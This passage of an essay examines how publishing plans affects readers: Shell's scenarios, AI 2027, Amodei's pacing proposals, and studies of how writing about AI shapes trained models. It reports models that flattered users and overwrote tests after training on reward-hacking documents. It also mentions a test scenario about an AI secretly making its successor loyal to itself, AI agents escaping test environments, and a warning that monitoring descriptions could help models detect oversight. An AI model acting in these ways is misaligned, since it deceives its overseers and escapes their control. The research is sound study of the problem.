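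This is true of readers who share the goal, but opponents can read a backcast too. Suppose the government in the earlier example, which aims to cut emissions by 90 per cent, publishes a path on which it stops approving coal plants in year 3. Developers would have two years to get as many plants approved as they could, and emissions might end up higher than if the government had announced the ban on the day it took effect. Robinson claimed only that backcasting reduces the problem, which seems right.

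After the 1972 scenarios, Shell's planners tried to get governments to respond. According to Wack, they gave presentations to the governments of the main oil-importing countries, showing what a disruption would do to their balance of payments, inflation and use of resources. The planners concluded from these discussions that governments would react only after a disruption. Wack joked that his team had not yet learned to change governments' view of the world.

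The briefings were still useful to Shell. One of the 1972 scenarios, in which the world muddled through, required importing countries to cut their oil consumption immediately and with great foresight. After meeting some of the officials who would have to do this, the planners dropped the scenario. In the model's terms, they had learned that *b* was close to zero for these readers, so they did not need to adjust their forecast for a government response.

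Shell's analysis could have done harm by teaching the exporters how much they would gain by limiting supply, but they had already worked this out. Wack quotes an oil newsletter of February 1972 in which the Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, argued for leaving oil in the ground.

Military planners decide what to reveal according to what they want the enemy to do. Japan hid its plan to attack Pearl Harbor because the attack depended on surprise. A threat to retaliate deters only an enemy who knows about it, so NATO announces that it will treat an attack on one member as an attack on all, but does not publish which units would go where. Publicity can also backfire, as when America's open naval building programme gave Japan a reason to attack early.

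### AI 2027 and the race with China

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In May, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

Critics of the scenario feared this response. In the story, an American company is only months ahead of a Chinese rival and both governments treat AI as a national contest, so a reader could easily conclude that America should hurry. The AI researcher Saffron Huang objected that the scenario made frightening outcomes more likely by making them seem unavoidable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei similarly calls the belief that AI will inevitably lead to doom "false and self-fulfilling". Officials who are sure that nobody can stop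 a race have no reason to spend months negotiating a treaty.

The authors reply in the scenario itself that they were trying to predict events, not recommend them, and that they do not endorse many of the choices in its two endings. They also invited readers to write alternatives. In the ending where the American company keeps racing, it loses control of its AI, which later kills nearly everyone, so someone who believes the whole scenario should want to avoid a race. The danger is that a reader who believes China is close behind, but doubts that the company would lose control, will see the scenario as an argument for speed.

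Vance's answer does not show that *AI 2027* had this effect on him. He had already warned against heavy regulation of AI in a speech in Paris that February, two months before the scenario came out. To find out what the scenario changed, someone would have to question officials and trace their later decisions, as Quist did for the Dutch projects.

The AI Futures Project has since become much more explicit about what it wants. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that America should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. In Lifland's view, America should resume only if the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race, and even then it should go as slowly as it can without losing.

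Chinese officials can read this too, which may help. They can see from it that they would not be racing alone if they refused a deal, so it works a little like NATO's promise. But they can also see that some Americans regard the pause as temporary, and they may want guarantees before slowing down themselves.

### Amodei's public commitments

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has tried to change what his competitors do by publishing. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promising to match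 the commitment on evaluators.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains the theory behind this, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. If he is right, a public commitment is usefully self-fulfilling. The evidence is his own account of his company's influence, though Altman's promise is a documented example of a competitor at least saying it would follow.

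The second essay, published on 30 November, proposes five elements for a law. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government or licensed testers could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do in banks.
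- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had kept up.

Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. During the delay, it moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. According to Parekh, Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

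A competitor who reads this can match Anthropic or take advantage of it. Amodei notes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. That could explain why he wants the law to require a much longer wait than he will accept alone, since a law would also delay his competitors. The Straits Times gives a less flattering reason, pressure from investors to keep releasing models. Both could be true. Amodei could make the first explanation more convincing by publicly promising to wait 60 days if OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same, provided competition law allows it. Anthropic would lose nothing if they refused, and the promise would give them a reason to agree.

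Some readers think the 14-day wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. He supposes there might be six more model generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days at most, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he doubts domestic measures can be enough.

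Other readers distrust the author. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He meant that large companies could afford the rules and small ones could not. By Parekh's account, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which weakens this objection, though they would still make it more expensive for a new company to get there. In September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. By October, Washington had lost patience with AI leaders generally, according to Curi (2026) in *Washington's message to AI execs*. The same proposal might have persuaded more officials if somebody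 with less to gain had written it.

Governments were slow to respond at first. VandeHei and Allen count eleven weeks from the first essay to the second without a new law, although the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by 4 December Congress had three serious bills that would each let the government block dangerous models. The second essay can hardly have prompted them, because it had appeared only four days earlier, legislators do not write long bills that quickly, and one of the three was a revision of an earlier bill. The September essay may have helped, but AI agents had also broken out of test environments that summer, so legislators may have been reacting to events, much as the governments that Shell briefed did.

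### AI models as readers

AI models also learn from what people publish about AI. Developers train them on huge collections of internet text, which include safety plans, research papers and film scripts about murderous robots. Some researchers worry that a model trained on many descriptions of AI deceiving people will learn that this is how an AI behaves.

Anthropic researchers tested a version of this question in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents that described Anthropic's Claude as prone to exploiting flaws in how people score its work. The documents gave no examples to copy, but the model still became more likely to flatter users, and it occasionally tried to cheat on programming tasks by overwriting the tests. Further standard training removed the most serious cheating.

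In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) went further and trained four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary internet text. Another was trained on the same text after a keyword filter had removed about 9 per cent of the documents, including most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in dangerous situations.

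The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios and asked them to choose between a good action and a bad one. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the scenarios from texts about AI safety. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027* where an AI designs its own successor, the model must choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles and similar sources. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, which were drawn from textbooks.

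| What the model read | Bad choices, questions from articles | Bad choices, questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9 per cent | 6 per cent |

The good stories had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations the stories did not cover. The bad stories added 6 percentage points on the questions they covered and nothing on the others. The experiment is therefore better evidence that stories of good behaviour help than that stories of bad behaviour do harm. The filtered model's results suggest that ordinary writing about AI makes models worse, but the filter removed favourable, neutral and frightening writing alike, so the results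 do not show which kind was responsible.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. The model that had been given bad stories throughout its training now also did better than the ordinary-text model. Bad stories left a lasting effect in some other versions, when the researchers added them only near the end of the first stage of training.

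These models could not carry out complex tasks, so the researchers measured which of two actions a model picked rather than what it would do with real tools. They could afford to train each model only once, and they left out some of the training methods that leading companies use. Nobody knows whether the effects would be as large in a model like Claude Fable 5.2.

One more published scenario is unlikely to change a model's character, even if many people copy and discuss it. In the main stage of training, the researchers added about 5 billion tokens, or pieces of words, of each kind of story. A scenario of 50,000 words has about 65,000 tokens, so this was equivalent to roughly 75,000 scenarios. Developers can also deal with the problem better than writers can, because they can add stories of good behaviour to the training data. In this experiment, that lowered the models' scores on tests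 of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Many of the good stories described an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so writers can discuss the dangers openly and still give models a good example.

Tice and colleagues warn that detailed descriptions of how people monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when somebody is watching. Reading one such description once, in training or on the web, might be enough.

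### How much should planners publish?

| | Scrutiny | Coordination | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish everything** | Anyone can look for bad assumptions | Competitors and governments can match the plan or rely on it | Thieves, hostile states and AI models can learn how to get around it |
| **Publish part** | Outsiders can check what they see, and need someone they trust to check the rest | Others can respond to the promises and triggers | Depends on what the planners leave out |
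| **Keep it secret** | Only insiders can find mistakes | Only partners whom the planners tell can respond | Hard, unless somebody leaks the plan |

The main drawback of secrecy is that a plan gets less scrutiny, as happened in the planning for Iraq. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem with a draft of a federal AI law. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reports that after the draft leaked, Amodei admitted that Anthropic should not have presented it as a complete bill and that the clause letting federal law override state law was too broad. If Anthropic had published the draft as a rough proposal, critics could have pointed out the clause without also suspecting the company of hiding it.

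It is a mistake to publish the full details of anything that works only while an opponent does not know about it. A company that lists its unrepaired security holes is helping thieves. If it publishes the exact tests it gives its models, future models may recognise them, which would make their good results less informative.

Planners can decide which parts of a plan to publish by asking whether each part works better if the actors in the plan know about it. A promise to stop training after an AI escapes works better in public, because competitors can match it and employees can complain if the company breaks it. Publishing the plan's assumptions also helps, since outsiders may know that one of them is false. The location of the monitors and the content of the tests should usually stay private, at least until the company replaces those monitors and tests.

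American AI companies already publish some information about their safety plans and risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' abilities and risks. It proposes that developers also publish regular reports on their overall risk and engage independent evaluators. Anthropic has released its August 2026 risk report with some passages removed.

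Readers of a redacted report cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped a thief or embarrassed the company. The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies could check, because they could read the full version. They could then briefly report how many passages the company removed and whether they agreed with the reason for each.
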